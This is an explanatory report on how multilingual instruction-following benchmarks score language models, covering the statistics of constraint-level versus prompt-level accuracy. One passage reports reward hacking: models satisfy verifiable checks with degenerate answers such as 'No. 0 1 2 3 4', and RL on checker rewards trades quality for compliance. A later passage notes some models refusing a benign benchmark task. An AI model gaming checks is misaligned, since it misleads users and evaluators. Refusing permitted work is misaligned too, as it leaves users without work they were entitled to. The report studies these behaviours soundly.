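# Multilingual instruction-following evaluation of large language models: constraint complexity, language resource level and measured accuracy

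## What a multilingual instruction-following test measures

An instruction-following test measures whether a large language model meets the explicit requirements in a request, such as a length, a keyword or a format. Researchers write the requests and check each of the model's answers against each requirement. In a multilingual test, researchers do this in several languages so they can compare a model's score in Hindi or Swahili with its score in English.

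A prompt might read, "Write a notice inviting the neighbours to a street party. Use exactly three bullet points, include the word 'music' at least twice and do not use any commas." The model might give the date in the first bullet, promise live music until eight in the second, and ask guests in the third to bring a dish and name the music they like. That answer passes if it contains no commas. If the date reads "Saturday, 6 June", the answer breaks one of the three requirements and the whole notice fails.

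The Spanish request is the same, except that the required word is "música", with its accent. A Spanish notice that uses "música" once and then "canciones" (songs) fails because it doesn't repeat "música" as required, although no neighbour would find anything wrong with it. A fluent English notice also fails because it never uses the Spanish word.

A prompt is the whole request, made up of a task (here, writing the notice) and one or more constraints. A constraint is one explicit requirement on the answer. All three in the example are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can check them without human or model judgement. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea as "verifiable instructions", and much of the later literature uses "instruction" where this report uses "constraint". The two types of score are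 the share of individual constraints met and the share of prompts with every constraint met.

### Checking by program and checking by model

A program checks the street-party notice by counting the lines that begin with a bullet mark, counting the occurrences of "music" and searching for commas. It can check any constraint defined by the characters in the answer, and its verdict on a given answer is always the same. It cannot check whether the notice sounds friendly or whether the party is really on Saturday. For tone, persona or audience, researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that assesses whether the answer meets the constraint. Its verdict can be wrong, and another judge may give a different one.

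*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters by having three judges score the same answers from 14 models. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the models' ranking. An LLM judge's ranking is therefore more reliable than its percentage scores, and a gap of a few points between papers that used different judges may not reflect any difference between the models.

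When the answers are in several languages, the judge also has to read all of them. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each prompt into yes/no questions, such as whether every section keeps to two sentences, and leaves those questions in English whatever the language of the answer. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, also sees the original English prompt. This keeps the criteria the same across languages, but it relies on GPT-4o reading Swahili as well as it reads English.

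*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check 32 of its 47 constraint types, such as a requirement that the first and last sentences be identical. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges those that depend on meaning or style. In samples scored by both the judge and humans, agreement was 97.3% in languages with plentiful data, 95.2% in the middle group and 94.6% in languages with little data. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge works about equally well across languages. Agreement is high in all three groups, but disagreement doubles from 2.7% in the top group to 5.4% in the bottom one, which matters if the difference under study is itself small.

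Programs that check responses also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has arguably complied, but a simple text match fails because of the formatting asterisks, so the researchers also compute a more lenient score that ignores such marks. Similar errors occur in other languages. If an instruction forbids commas, a program that searches only for the English comma will pass a Japanese notice full of Japanese commas, which are a different character. Liu and colleagues wrote their rules to allow for Bengali numerals and for the full-width punctuation of Chinese and Japanese.

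### IFEval, the common template

Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval in November 2023. The test includes only requirements that a simple program can check, because the other ways of grading had problems. Human raters were slow and expensive, and a different group might not reach the same verdicts. LLM judges were only as reliable as the judging model. The team left out requirements such as "write with a funny tone" because there was no clear standard for judging them.

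The test uses 25 types of constraint. Some require or forbid a keyword, or set how many times a keyword or letter must appear. Others set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or prescribe a layout, such as a title in double angle brackets, a fixed number of bullet points or an answer entirely in JSON, a data format that software can read. The rest include rules on capital letters, how the answer ends and what language it is in, and a ban on commas. Each type has adjustable values, so the required length may be 450 to 500 words in one prompt and 350 to 400 in another.

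Simply gluing constraints onto a task produces nonsense now and then, for example five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. It also produces monotonous prompts, and a model might then do well because it knows one phrasing. Zhou and colleagues worked in four steps to avoid this:

1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each.
2. They used a language model, guided by a few worked examples, to find illogical combinations, and removed them.
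3. They had a model rephrase the surviving prompts in more varied wording.
4. They checked and edited the results by hand, one by one.

The result was 541 English prompts. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) later counted 270 with a single constraint and 271 with two or more, in *Marco-Bench-MIF*.

Frontier models score close to the ceiling on IFEval, so it is now of little use for comparing the best models in English. Harder English tests have followed, including IFBench, which *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced with a new set of constraints. The paper acknowledges that many things real users ask for have no easily verifiable answer and that its own constraints can seem contrived. IFEval's constraints can seem contrived too, since few people need a letter to appear exactly nine times.

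Newer tests still use the original test's format because it is easy to copy. Each item consists of a prompt, the names of its constraint types and the values to check, and a shared set of programs checks whether responses meet the constraints. To add a language, a team translates the prompts, changes the values and fixes any programs that don't suit the new language. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a Russian adaptation in which human annotators translated the prompts, and constraints that counted a Latin letter were changed to count a Cyrillic one. *CAPITU* (2026) is a test for Brazilian Portuguese built around literature.

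### The multilingual tests so far

The larger tests cover many languages at once. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) translates IFEval-style prompts into seven languages and extends each into a three-turn conversation, with new constraints at each turn. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints from native speakers that have no English equivalent, such as a set number of the Spanish letter ñ or a ban on katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. Zeng and colleagues cover 30 languages, and *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers languages of South Asia. European-IFEval has the widest coverage. *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) assembled it from existing adaptations and applied one common set of checks.

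| Test | Source | Date | Languages | Checking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Zhou and colleagues | November 2023 | English | Program |
| Multi-IF | He and colleagues | November 2024 | English, French, Russian, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese | Program |
| M-IFEval | Dussolle and colleagues | February 2025 | French, Japanese, Spanish | Program |
| XIFBench | Li and colleagues | March 2025 | English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili | LLM judge (GPT-4o) |
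| Marco-Bench-MIF | Zeng and colleagues | July 2025 | 30 languages | Program |
| MaXIFE | Liu and colleagues | July 2025 | 23 languages | Program and LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| IndicIFEval | Jayakumar and colleagues | February 2026 | 14 Indic languages | Program, with word and sentence splitting for Indic scripts |
| European-IFEval | Sant and colleagues | September 2026 | 50 European languages and regional varieties | Program, with automatic language identification |

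Six of the eight tests score answers using programs alone, so most of what researchers know about instruction following across languages concerns requirements that can be checked from the characters of an answer. XIFBench instead includes constraints on content, style and situation that no program could check. Li and colleagues deliberately left out constraints on capital letters, alliteration and word counts because these depend on the language. Hindi scores from XIFBench and Multi-IF therefore measure rather different skills, though both are called instruction following.

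### Following a constraint and answering well

A program that counts bullet points doesn't check whether their content is any good. One of IFEval's sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London, 1876. Zhou and colleagues mark only the word limit as verifiable, so a response with the wrong name would also have passed. Dussolle and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own test, since text matching doesn't measure factual accuracy or translation quality.

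This caveat matters because higher compliance tended to go with lower answer quality in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave current models requests from IFBench, first alone and then with a constraint. Programs checked the constraint, and three LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer dealt with the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a proper explanation when it had only the request, and scored 9.33. When also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which received full credit from the program but 2.00 from the judges. The most compliant models lost the most quality when a constraint was added.

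Training a model to pass constraint checks can raise its benchmark score while making its answers worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way in five set-ups, using the constraint-checking programs as the source of reward. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27% to 45%, while average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

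In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial restrictions, such as IFEval's ban on commas (one of its 25 constraint types), to 40 English prompts. Seven models mostly obeyed, but their answers lost between 14% and 48% of their comprehensiveness in side-by-side comparisons. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were restricted, found the same pattern in the three models they examined. In a separate check on those three models, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. These results are evidence against two explanations for the loss: that judges merely prefer long answers, and that a constraint makes a good answer harder to write.

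The researchers then let the three models answer freely and rewrite the result under the restriction. Two of them kept more than 90% of the original length, compared with about half when they wrote under the restriction from the start. The third kept 59%, up from 13%. The models could therefore write fuller answers without commas than they did when restricted from the start. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the size of the loss may well differ in newer ones, but the results from Yoon and colleagues make it unlikely that the problem has gone away. Both sets of experiments used English prompts, so they do not show whether compliant answers lose more content in Hindi than in English.

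In a multilingual test, an answer can also have the right content but use the wrong language. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) score short answers in English, Spanish and Chinese separately for meaning, language and constraints. A Chinese answer that gives a meeting place as "Room 327" has the correct number but fails on language because "Room" is English. Averaged over 20 models, about 90% of answers met each requirement, and about 75% met all three. A single compliance score would not show which requirement an answer had failed.

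Even without judging quality, researchers can measure how accuracy changes with the number of constraints and with the language. For the street-party notice, they could increase the constraints from one to three to five, or keep the constraints the same and change the language from English to Spanish, or to Swahili, for which far less training text exists. To learn whether an additional constraint lowers accuracy more in Swahili than in English, they have to vary both the number of constraints and the language in the same experiment.

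## Scoring each constraint and scoring the whole prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a street-party notice and sets three constraints, one of which bans commas. If the model's only mistake is a comma, researchers can count the answer as two constraints met and one missed, or as one failed prompt. Most tests report both the share of constraints met (constraint-level accuracy) and the share of prompts with every constraint met (prompt-level accuracy). The two scores can differ widely on the same answers.

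Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. For m prompts, where prompt i has kᵢ constraints:

Constraint-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ kᵢ)

Prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The symbol Π means "multiply together", so a single 0 among the constraints makes the whole prompt score 0.

Suppose a model answers four prompts, each with the same three constraints:

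| Prompt | Three bullets | Keyword twice | No commas | Constraints met | Prompt passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-party notice | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 | no |
| Packing list for a hike | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 | no |
| Tips for a job interview | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Advert for a used bicycle | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | no |

The answers meet 9 of 12 constraints, so constraint-level accuracy is 75%. Only one of the four prompts passes, so prompt-level accuracy is 25%. If the model had made all three mistakes in the bicycle advert, constraint-level accuracy would still be 75%, but three prompts would pass, raising prompt-level accuracy to 75%. Prompt-level accuracy therefore depends on how the mistakes are spread across the prompts as well as on how many there are.

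*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, introduces a method that raised a small model's prompt-level accuracy on IFEval by 2.22 points over a standard version, but its constraint-level accuracy by only 0.96 points. IFEval's 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, so the model passed 12 more prompts while meeting only 8 more constraints, because the constraints it still missed fell in fewer prompts.

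An "instruction" is a single constraint in IFEval but a whole prompt in XIFBench. IFEval's "instruction-level accuracy" and XIFBench's "requirement following rate" are both constraint-level accuracy, while XIFBench's "instruction following rate" is prompt-level accuracy. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's Hindi answers reached 92.8% on requirements and 73.8% on instructions. The 73.8% is not comparable with an instruction-level score from IFEval, because it covers whole prompts rather than single constraints.

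### Strict and loose scoring

Under strict scoring, a program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, the program also checks cleaned-up versions of the answer, and a constraint passes if any version meets it. Zhou and colleagues use three clean-ups: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (often "Hope it helps."). The possible combinations of these clean-ups give eight versions, including the original.

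Loose scoring passes good answers that have harmless extras, but it also passes some bad ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that an answer can break a word limit and still pass once its first line is removed. In the street-party example, suppose the notice's first line is the bullet "Saturday, 6 June". Without that line the notice has no commas, so it passes the comma ban. The original has three bullets and two mentions of "music", so it passes the other two checks. The whole prompt then passes, although no single version has both three bullets and no commas. Because of such false passes, Zhou and colleagues use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

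In the 30-language test by Zeng and colleagues, loose scores were typically 3 to 5 points higher than strict ones, and the choice between them can change which model ranks higher. At the prompt level, Gemma2-9B led Aya-expanse-32B by 52.0% to 49.7% under strict scoring but trailed it by 54.5% to 55.6% under loose scoring. Zeng and colleagues also average the strict and loose scores at both levels into a single figure, on which the two models almost tie at 63.1% and 63.0%. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) similarly averages strict and loose scores in a six-language test. Such averages are not directly comparable with either score alone.

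Some papers use "strict" differently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses it for prompt-level accuracy, whether or not the program cleans up the answer first.

### Compounding

Prompt-level accuracy falls as researchers add constraints, even if the model is just as good at each one as before. This effect is called compounding. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all k constraints in a prompt with probability pᵏ.

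Now suppose that p is 0.95 in language A and 0.85 in language B:

| Constraints per prompt (k) | Language A (0.95ᵏ) | Language B (0.85ᵏ) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 61.4% | 24.3 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 44.4% | 33.0 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 19.7% | 40.2 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 3.9% | 32.0 |
| 30 | 21.5% | 0.8% | 20.7 |

The gap quadruples between one constraint and ten, although the model's skill at each constraint never changes in either language. After ten constraints the gap shrinks, because language B's score is already close to zero while language A's is still falling. For this invented model, the widening gap in the first four rows comes from compounding, not from any special difficulty with long lists of constraints in language B. Measurements on real models are needed to show whether scores in Hindi or Swahili fall faster than compounding predicts.

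The same arithmetic makes it risky to compare gaps across tests. IFEval has about 1.5 constraints per prompt, so a model with these two values of p would have a much smaller prompt-level gap there than on a test with five constraints per prompt.

The formula also needs the right value of p. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, extended IFEval to ten constraints per prompt and tried to predict prompt-level accuracy by multiplying the success rates of the individual constraints. When they measured those rates with each constraint on its own, the predictions were off by an average of 21 points at five constraints and 34 points at ten. When they measured the rates in prompts with the same number of constraints, the errors fell to 4 and 2 points. Multiplication worked well, but the success rates changed as constraints were added. In an extreme case from their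 programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only constraint and 20% of the time alongside five others.

These results suggest that prompt-level accuracy can fall for two separate reasons, compounding and a drop in p itself. Researchers need constraint-level accuracy at each k to tell them apart. Compounding is enough to explain the fall if constraint-level accuracy stays level, but if that drops too, the model is also getting worse at the individual constraints.

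### When misses are not independent

A single mistake, such as misunderstanding the task or answering in the wrong language, can make a model miss several constraints at once. A model that replies to a Swahili prompt in English will probably miss every constraint that requires a Swahili word, though it may still produce the right number of bullets. In the evaluation that *Jais 2* (2026) describes for a family of Arabic-centred models, an answer in the wrong language scores zero, however many of the explicit constraints it meets.

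Smaller errors can also break more than one constraint. Vasileva gave 15 models English prompts with up to 12 constraints and measured how often pairs of constraints failed together. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together, the average was only 0.067, but it reached about 0.5 for some pairs that depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, a model that writes six sentences instead of five can break both a rule on the number of sentences and a rule that their first letters spell a five-letter word.

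Prompts also differ in difficulty. A test may combine easy prompts, on which a model rarely misses a constraint, with hard ones, on which it misses many. Even if misses are independent within each group, across the whole test they cluster in the hard prompts.

Both kinds of clustering raise prompt-level accuracy above pᵏ. Language B, for example, would still have a constraint-level accuracy of 85% if the model met every constraint in an easy half of its prompts and 70% of the constraints in a hard half. With three constraints per prompt, all the easy prompts would pass, as would 0.7³, or 34.3%, of the hard ones. The overall score would be 67.2%, compared with 61.4% if every prompt were equally difficult. The score is higher because moving half the prompts from 85% to 100% raises their pass rate by 38.6 points, while moving the other half from 85% to 70% lowers theirs by only 27.1 points.

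Wrong-language answers work in the same way, except that one group is small and fails completely. If one answer in ten is in the wrong language and meets none of its constraints, the other nine must meet 94.4% of theirs for the average to be 85%.

| Constraints per prompt (k) | Independent misses, equal difficulty | Half easy (100%), half hard (70%) | One answer in ten fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
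| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 67.2% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 58.4% | 67.6% |
| 10 | 19.7% | 51.4% | 50.8% |

This matters for comparisons between languages because wrong-language answers may be common in one language and rare in another. If a model's constraint-level scores are 95% in language A and 85% in language B, and its misses in A are independent, its whole-prompt score in A at five constraints is 77.4%. Its score in B is 33 points lower if the misses there are also independent, but only 10 points lower if one answer in ten fails every constraint. A gap that grows less than compounding predicts therefore doesn't prove that the model handles long lists of constraints well in language B, because it may be failing some prompts completely.

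Pooling the models has a large effect in Vasileva's results. At eight constraints, the 15 models together met 40.7% of individual constraints and passed 5.7% of prompts. If each constraint were met independently at the pooled rate, less than 0.1% of prompts would pass. But the models' own rates ranged from 12% to 80%, and raising each rate to the eighth power before averaging gives a pass rate of about 1.5%. Combining strong and weak models therefore explains part of the gap between the predicted and actual pass rates. Differences in difficulty between prompts and failures with a shared cause can explain more of it.

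Xu and colleagues found a similar excess with only three constraints. On average, their 14 models met at most 40.1% of individual constraints, however many a prompt contained. If the constraints were independent, the models would pass at most 6.4% of three-constraint prompts, but they passed 12.5%.

Conflicting constraints instead push prompt-level accuracy below pᵏ. One of Vasileva's examples bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". A model that obeys each rule half the time has a constraint-level accuracy of 50%. If the two were independent, 25% of its answers would obey both, but no answer can. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts of this kind, and no model passed any of them.

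Most conflicts between constraints are milder. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests how models follow complex requests about videos, describes a trade-off between giving a complete answer and keeping within a strict length limit. This trade-off could differ between languages, since the same content may take more words or characters in one than in another.

Mixing easy and hard constraints within a prompt also lowers the score slightly. A model that meets one constraint 95% of the time and another 75% of the time meets both 71.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% if it meets each constraint 85% of the time. Variation in difficulty between prompts raises the score instead.

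### Whether the gap grew depends on the scale

Even with perfectly independent misses, researchers can disagree about whether the gap between two languages has grown. They can subtract one pass rate from the other, as in the points above, or divide one by the other. They can also compare failure rates, or use log-odds, a scale common in statistics. The odds are the pass rate divided by the failure rate, so a pass rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For languages A and B, with independent misses, the four comparisons give:

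| Constraints per prompt (k) | Gap in points | A's pass rate ÷ B's | B's failure rate ÷ A's | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.12 | 3.00 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 1.40 | 2.71 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 1.74 | 2.46 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 40.2 | 3.04 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 32.0 | 9.25 | 1.50 | 2.63 |

Whether the model's gap grows or shrinks as constraints are added depends on how it is measured. From one constraint to ten, the gap grows in percentage points, in the ratio of pass rates and in log-odds, but shrinks in the ratio of failure rates. From ten to twenty, the gap in percentage points also shrinks, while the ratio of pass rates triples.

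Published results show the difference too. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests whether models follow constraints on translation tasks when the request itself is in one of seven languages. Averaged over all models, the range between the best and worst of these languages was 0.054 with a single constraint and 0.050 with several. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, however, the range relative to the model's score doubled, from 26.9% to 53.8%. The average and the single-model figure are not directly comparable, but a relative range can double because the score has halved while the distance between the languages stays the same.

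The best scale depends on the question. For a company deciding whether to offer a service in Swahili, the gap in percentage points is probably the most useful, because it gives the number of additional requests per hundred that will fail. The gap doesn't show whether each constraint has become harder to satisfy.

Using log-odds does not solve that problem. Researchers often use logistic regression, which works in log-odds, to test whether the effect of one factor depends on another. With enough data from languages A and B, the regression would show an interaction between language and the number of constraints, because compounding alone widens the gap in log-odds from 1.21 to 1.81 by ten constraints.

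One way to remove compounding is to take the k-th root of prompt-level accuracy, where k is the number of constraints in the prompt, but this works only if misses are independent. In language B, the fifth root of 44.4% is 85%, the success rate per constraint. If that rate is still 85% but one answer in ten misses every constraint and the other misses are independent, prompt-level accuracy is 67.6%. Its fifth root is 92.5%, which overstates the success rate per constraint.

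Comparing constraint-level accuracy at each value of k is safer because it requires no assumption about how misses cluster. In the invented example, the gap between the languages is 10 points at every k. In real data, accuracy may fall in both languages, and the comparison then depends again on the scale. If constraint-level accuracy falls from 95% to 90% in language A and from 85% to 78% in language B, the gap grows from 10 to 12 points, but the ratio of failure rates falls from 3 to 2.2. A researcher who says that added constraints hurt more in language B therefore has to specify whether they are comparing percentage points or ratios of failure rates.

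## What makes a set of constraints complex, and how accuracy falls

The constraints in the invented examples above were all equally hard, and each prompt simply listed them. Real prompts vary more. Researchers may call a prompt complex because it has many constraints, because one of them is hard to meet, because the constraints depend on each other, or because they stay in force over a whole conversation. Each of these could complicate the street-party notice:

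| Source of complexity | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Many constraints | "Write the notice in three bullet points. Mention 'music' twice, use no commas, stay under 60 words and end with a question." |
| One hard constraint | "Write the notice in exactly 300 characters." |
| A condition | "If the party is on a weekday, give the finishing time in the first sentence. Otherwise, end with a rain date." |
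| Nesting | "Use two headings, Programme and Practical Details. Under Practical Details, list three items and write the second in capitals." |
| Constraints that stay in force | "Don't use commas in this notice or in any later version." Three messages later: "Now add the bus routes." |

The number of constraints is the easiest of these to measure, but on its own it is a poor guide to difficulty. In tests by Vasileva, models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time but hit an exact word count at most 15% of the time. One constraint used by Xu and colleagues requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models they tested failed it in all 369 attempts. The other two, both versions of Google's Gemini, succeeded in 6 of 62 attempts.

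Two tests from 2024 separated some of these properties. FollowBench adds one constraint at a time, up to five, and uses GPT-4 to judge the open-ended ones. ComplexBench varies how the constraints combine. The answer may have to meet all of them together, follow them as a sequence of steps, select which ones apply, or handle one nested inside another. Vasileva treats the two tests as complementary, since FollowBench varies the number of constraints and ComplexBench their structure.

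IFEval is simple by all of these standards. About half of its prompts have a single constraint, and the rest have two or three. Zeng and colleagues classify 109 of the single constraints as concerning the answer's form and 161 as concerning its content. Of the prompts with more than one constraint, 128 combine only form constraints, 18 combine only content constraints, and 125 mix the two. Each prompt gives all its constraints in one message. A near-perfect IFEval score is therefore evidence only that a model can follow short, flat lists of constraints.

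### From one constraint to twelve

To test longer lists of constraints, Vasileva built Constraint Saturation Evaluation. A program takes a topic and adds between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn at random from 36 types. For example, one prompt with four constraints requests a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e". The essay must also have three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contain no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other programs check the answers, without an LLM judge. They ran 369,753 individual checks on the answers from 15 models, and 314,108 of these were for prompts that a model could in principle satisfy.

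Prompts with more constraints might be harder for reasons other than the number of constraints, and several features of the design guard against this. The values in each constraint, such as a word count, come from the same range however many constraints a prompt has, and the constraints appear in random order. A compatibility check removes combinations that no answer could satisfy. It rejects about 32% of combinations at four constraints and about 98% at twelve, so the prompts with the most constraints come from a narrower selection. Vasileva compared how hard the selected constraints were on their own and found no significant difference between prompts with few constraints and prompts with many.

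With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. With twelve, the figures were 29.2% and 1.4%. Whole-prompt accuracy fell partly because the models had to meet more constraints at once, and partly because they met each one less often. Each added constraint cut the share of individual constraints met to about 92% of its previous level.

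Individual models varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints when prompts had one constraint and 80.2% when they had eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 80.8% to 12.1%. With three constraints per prompt, 12 of the 15 models failed more than half of their prompts.

The 5.7% accuracy at eight constraints is far above the roughly 0.08% that simple multiplication predicts (0.41⁸). Allowing for the different success rates of the 15 models, as the previous section explained, raises the prediction to about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of that 1.5%, because the weaker models' success rates become very small when raised to the eighth power.

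The remaining gap, from 1.5% to 5.7%, suggests that each model's misses cluster in certain prompts. Some of this clustering comes from answers that fail as a whole. The models had to put their final answer between two markers. If the markers were missing, the program scored the entire response, including any written-out reasoning, and many constraints failed together. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the markers in 73% of its responses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 47%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused the task in about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

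An experiment with repeated attempts supports the same conclusion. Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try met every constraint. If the tries had been independent, each model's largest gain in pass rate would have been 51 to 54 points. The largest gains were only 22 to 24 points, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. This suggests that some prompts are consistently easy or consistently hard for a given model.

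Other remedies helped less. Telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having models check and revise their own answers raised the overall pass rate by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

### A steep fall without a threshold

Vasileva calls the collapse in whole-prompt accuracy a "phase transition". In physics, the term describes an abrupt change at a critical point, such as water freezing at 0 °C. Some randomly generated logic problems show a similar change, where almost all are solvable until the density of conditions passes a critical value, and then almost none are. If instruction following worked like this, a model's accuracy would stay high up to some number of constraints and then drop suddenly.

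The measured curve has no such point. Vasileva fitted a smooth exponential to the whole-prompt results, and in that fit each additional constraint reduces the pass rate to about 69% of its previous value. The table compares that curve with plain compounding, which assumes that a model has a 70.7% chance of meeting each constraint, however many there are.

| Constraints per prompt (k) | Individual constraints met | Whole prompts passed (fitted curve) | Plain compounding (0.707ᵏ) |
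|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 69.0% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 32.7% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 15.6% | 17.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The last two columns never differ by more than about 3 points, so compounding alone is enough to produce a fall of this shape. However, the match is this close partly by luck. The models' success rate per constraint fell from 70.7%, which should have made the pass rate fall much faster, but the clustering of misses and the differences between models raised the pass rate by a similar amount. Someone who saw only the whole-prompt scores would wrongly conclude that extra constraints had no effect on how well a model follows each one.

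Vasileva accepts that multiplication explains the curve without any special interaction between constraints. But the paper also places a limit on reliable performance at five or six constraints and compares it with the limits of human working memory. A true threshold would stay in roughly the same place whatever pass rate was required, and this one moves. GPT-5.5 falls below a 50% pass rate at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus at six and most other models at two or three. If the required pass rate is 90%, most models can handle only one or two constraints.

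Individual models could still have a threshold that doesn't show in the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to having one, meeting 71.2% of individual constraints at two per prompt and 28.0% at four. Part of this drop is due to the output limit, which for most models was 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), including reasoning. In a control run with a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three. "Steep decline" describes these results better than "phase transition".

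### Constraints that arrive during a conversation

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues spread the constraints over several messages. They took topics from existing user requests, removed the original formatting rules and added one to three constraints from IFBench. One language model played the user and another played the assistant to produce conversations with four to ten user messages. The first constraint appears in the opening message and any others come later. The model under test writes only the final answer, which must satisfy all the constraints.

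In one conversation, the user first requests a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. In the third message, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the fourth, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Claude Opus 4.6 carried over both rules but failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro passed.

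The researchers kept a task only if a strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, had solved it at least once in eight attempts. This left 1,245 tasks that programs can check, after some rebalancing. The results are averages over 14 models:

| Constraints per task | Tasks | Individual constraints met | Whole tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
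| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a pass rate of 59.3% on tasks with one constraint, 31.6% on those with three and 48.4% overall. From one constraint to three, the pass rate fell by about half for both Gemini models and by roughly two-thirds for the other models, whether they started at 16% or 41%.

A second set of 1,471 tasks has up to 20 requirements each, many about tone, persona or scope. On these tasks, the models met 90.6% of individual requirements, but whole-task accuracy fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

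Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder, since the share of individual constraints met stays roughly level. Vasileva found otherwise, with that share falling from 70.7% to 61.4% by three constraints. The way ComplexIF selects its tasks may explain the difference. It kept a task with three constraints only if a strong model could meet all three in the same answer, so it was more likely to exclude combinations that included a very hard constraint. The constraints in tasks with more of them may therefore be easier, which would hide a decline. The rise in the share met from 33.4% with one constraint to 40.1% with two supports this explanation, because an extra constraint is unlikely to make the others easier.

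Conversation length had no detectable effect. Each additional user message changed the share of models solving a task by an estimated +0.53 points, with a standard error of 0.46. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer. However, these conversations had at most ten user messages. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

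Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, but lengthened its average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. With reasoning off, moving from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion one added only about 7 points. In the main comparison, the proprietary models reasoned and most of the open-weight ones did not, so part of the gap between the two groups comes from this difference in settings.

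### Constraints inside other constraints

Many prompts in working software prescribe a structure and then set rules for its parts. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from open-source applications. Of the 606 that prescribed a structured format, 411 contained at least one nested requirement.

Their test has 600 English prompts, with 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0, a model might have to write a poem in lowercase. In one depth 3 prompt, it must write a riddle as a JSON object that contains another object, whose "Sources" entry must be a list of three different items, with the second in lowercase. A program finds each part of the answer and checks it in its place. If the list is missing, the checks on its contents also fail. IFEval's programs check the whole answer for lowercase text or a keyword, so they could pass an answer that had the right words in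 the wrong section.

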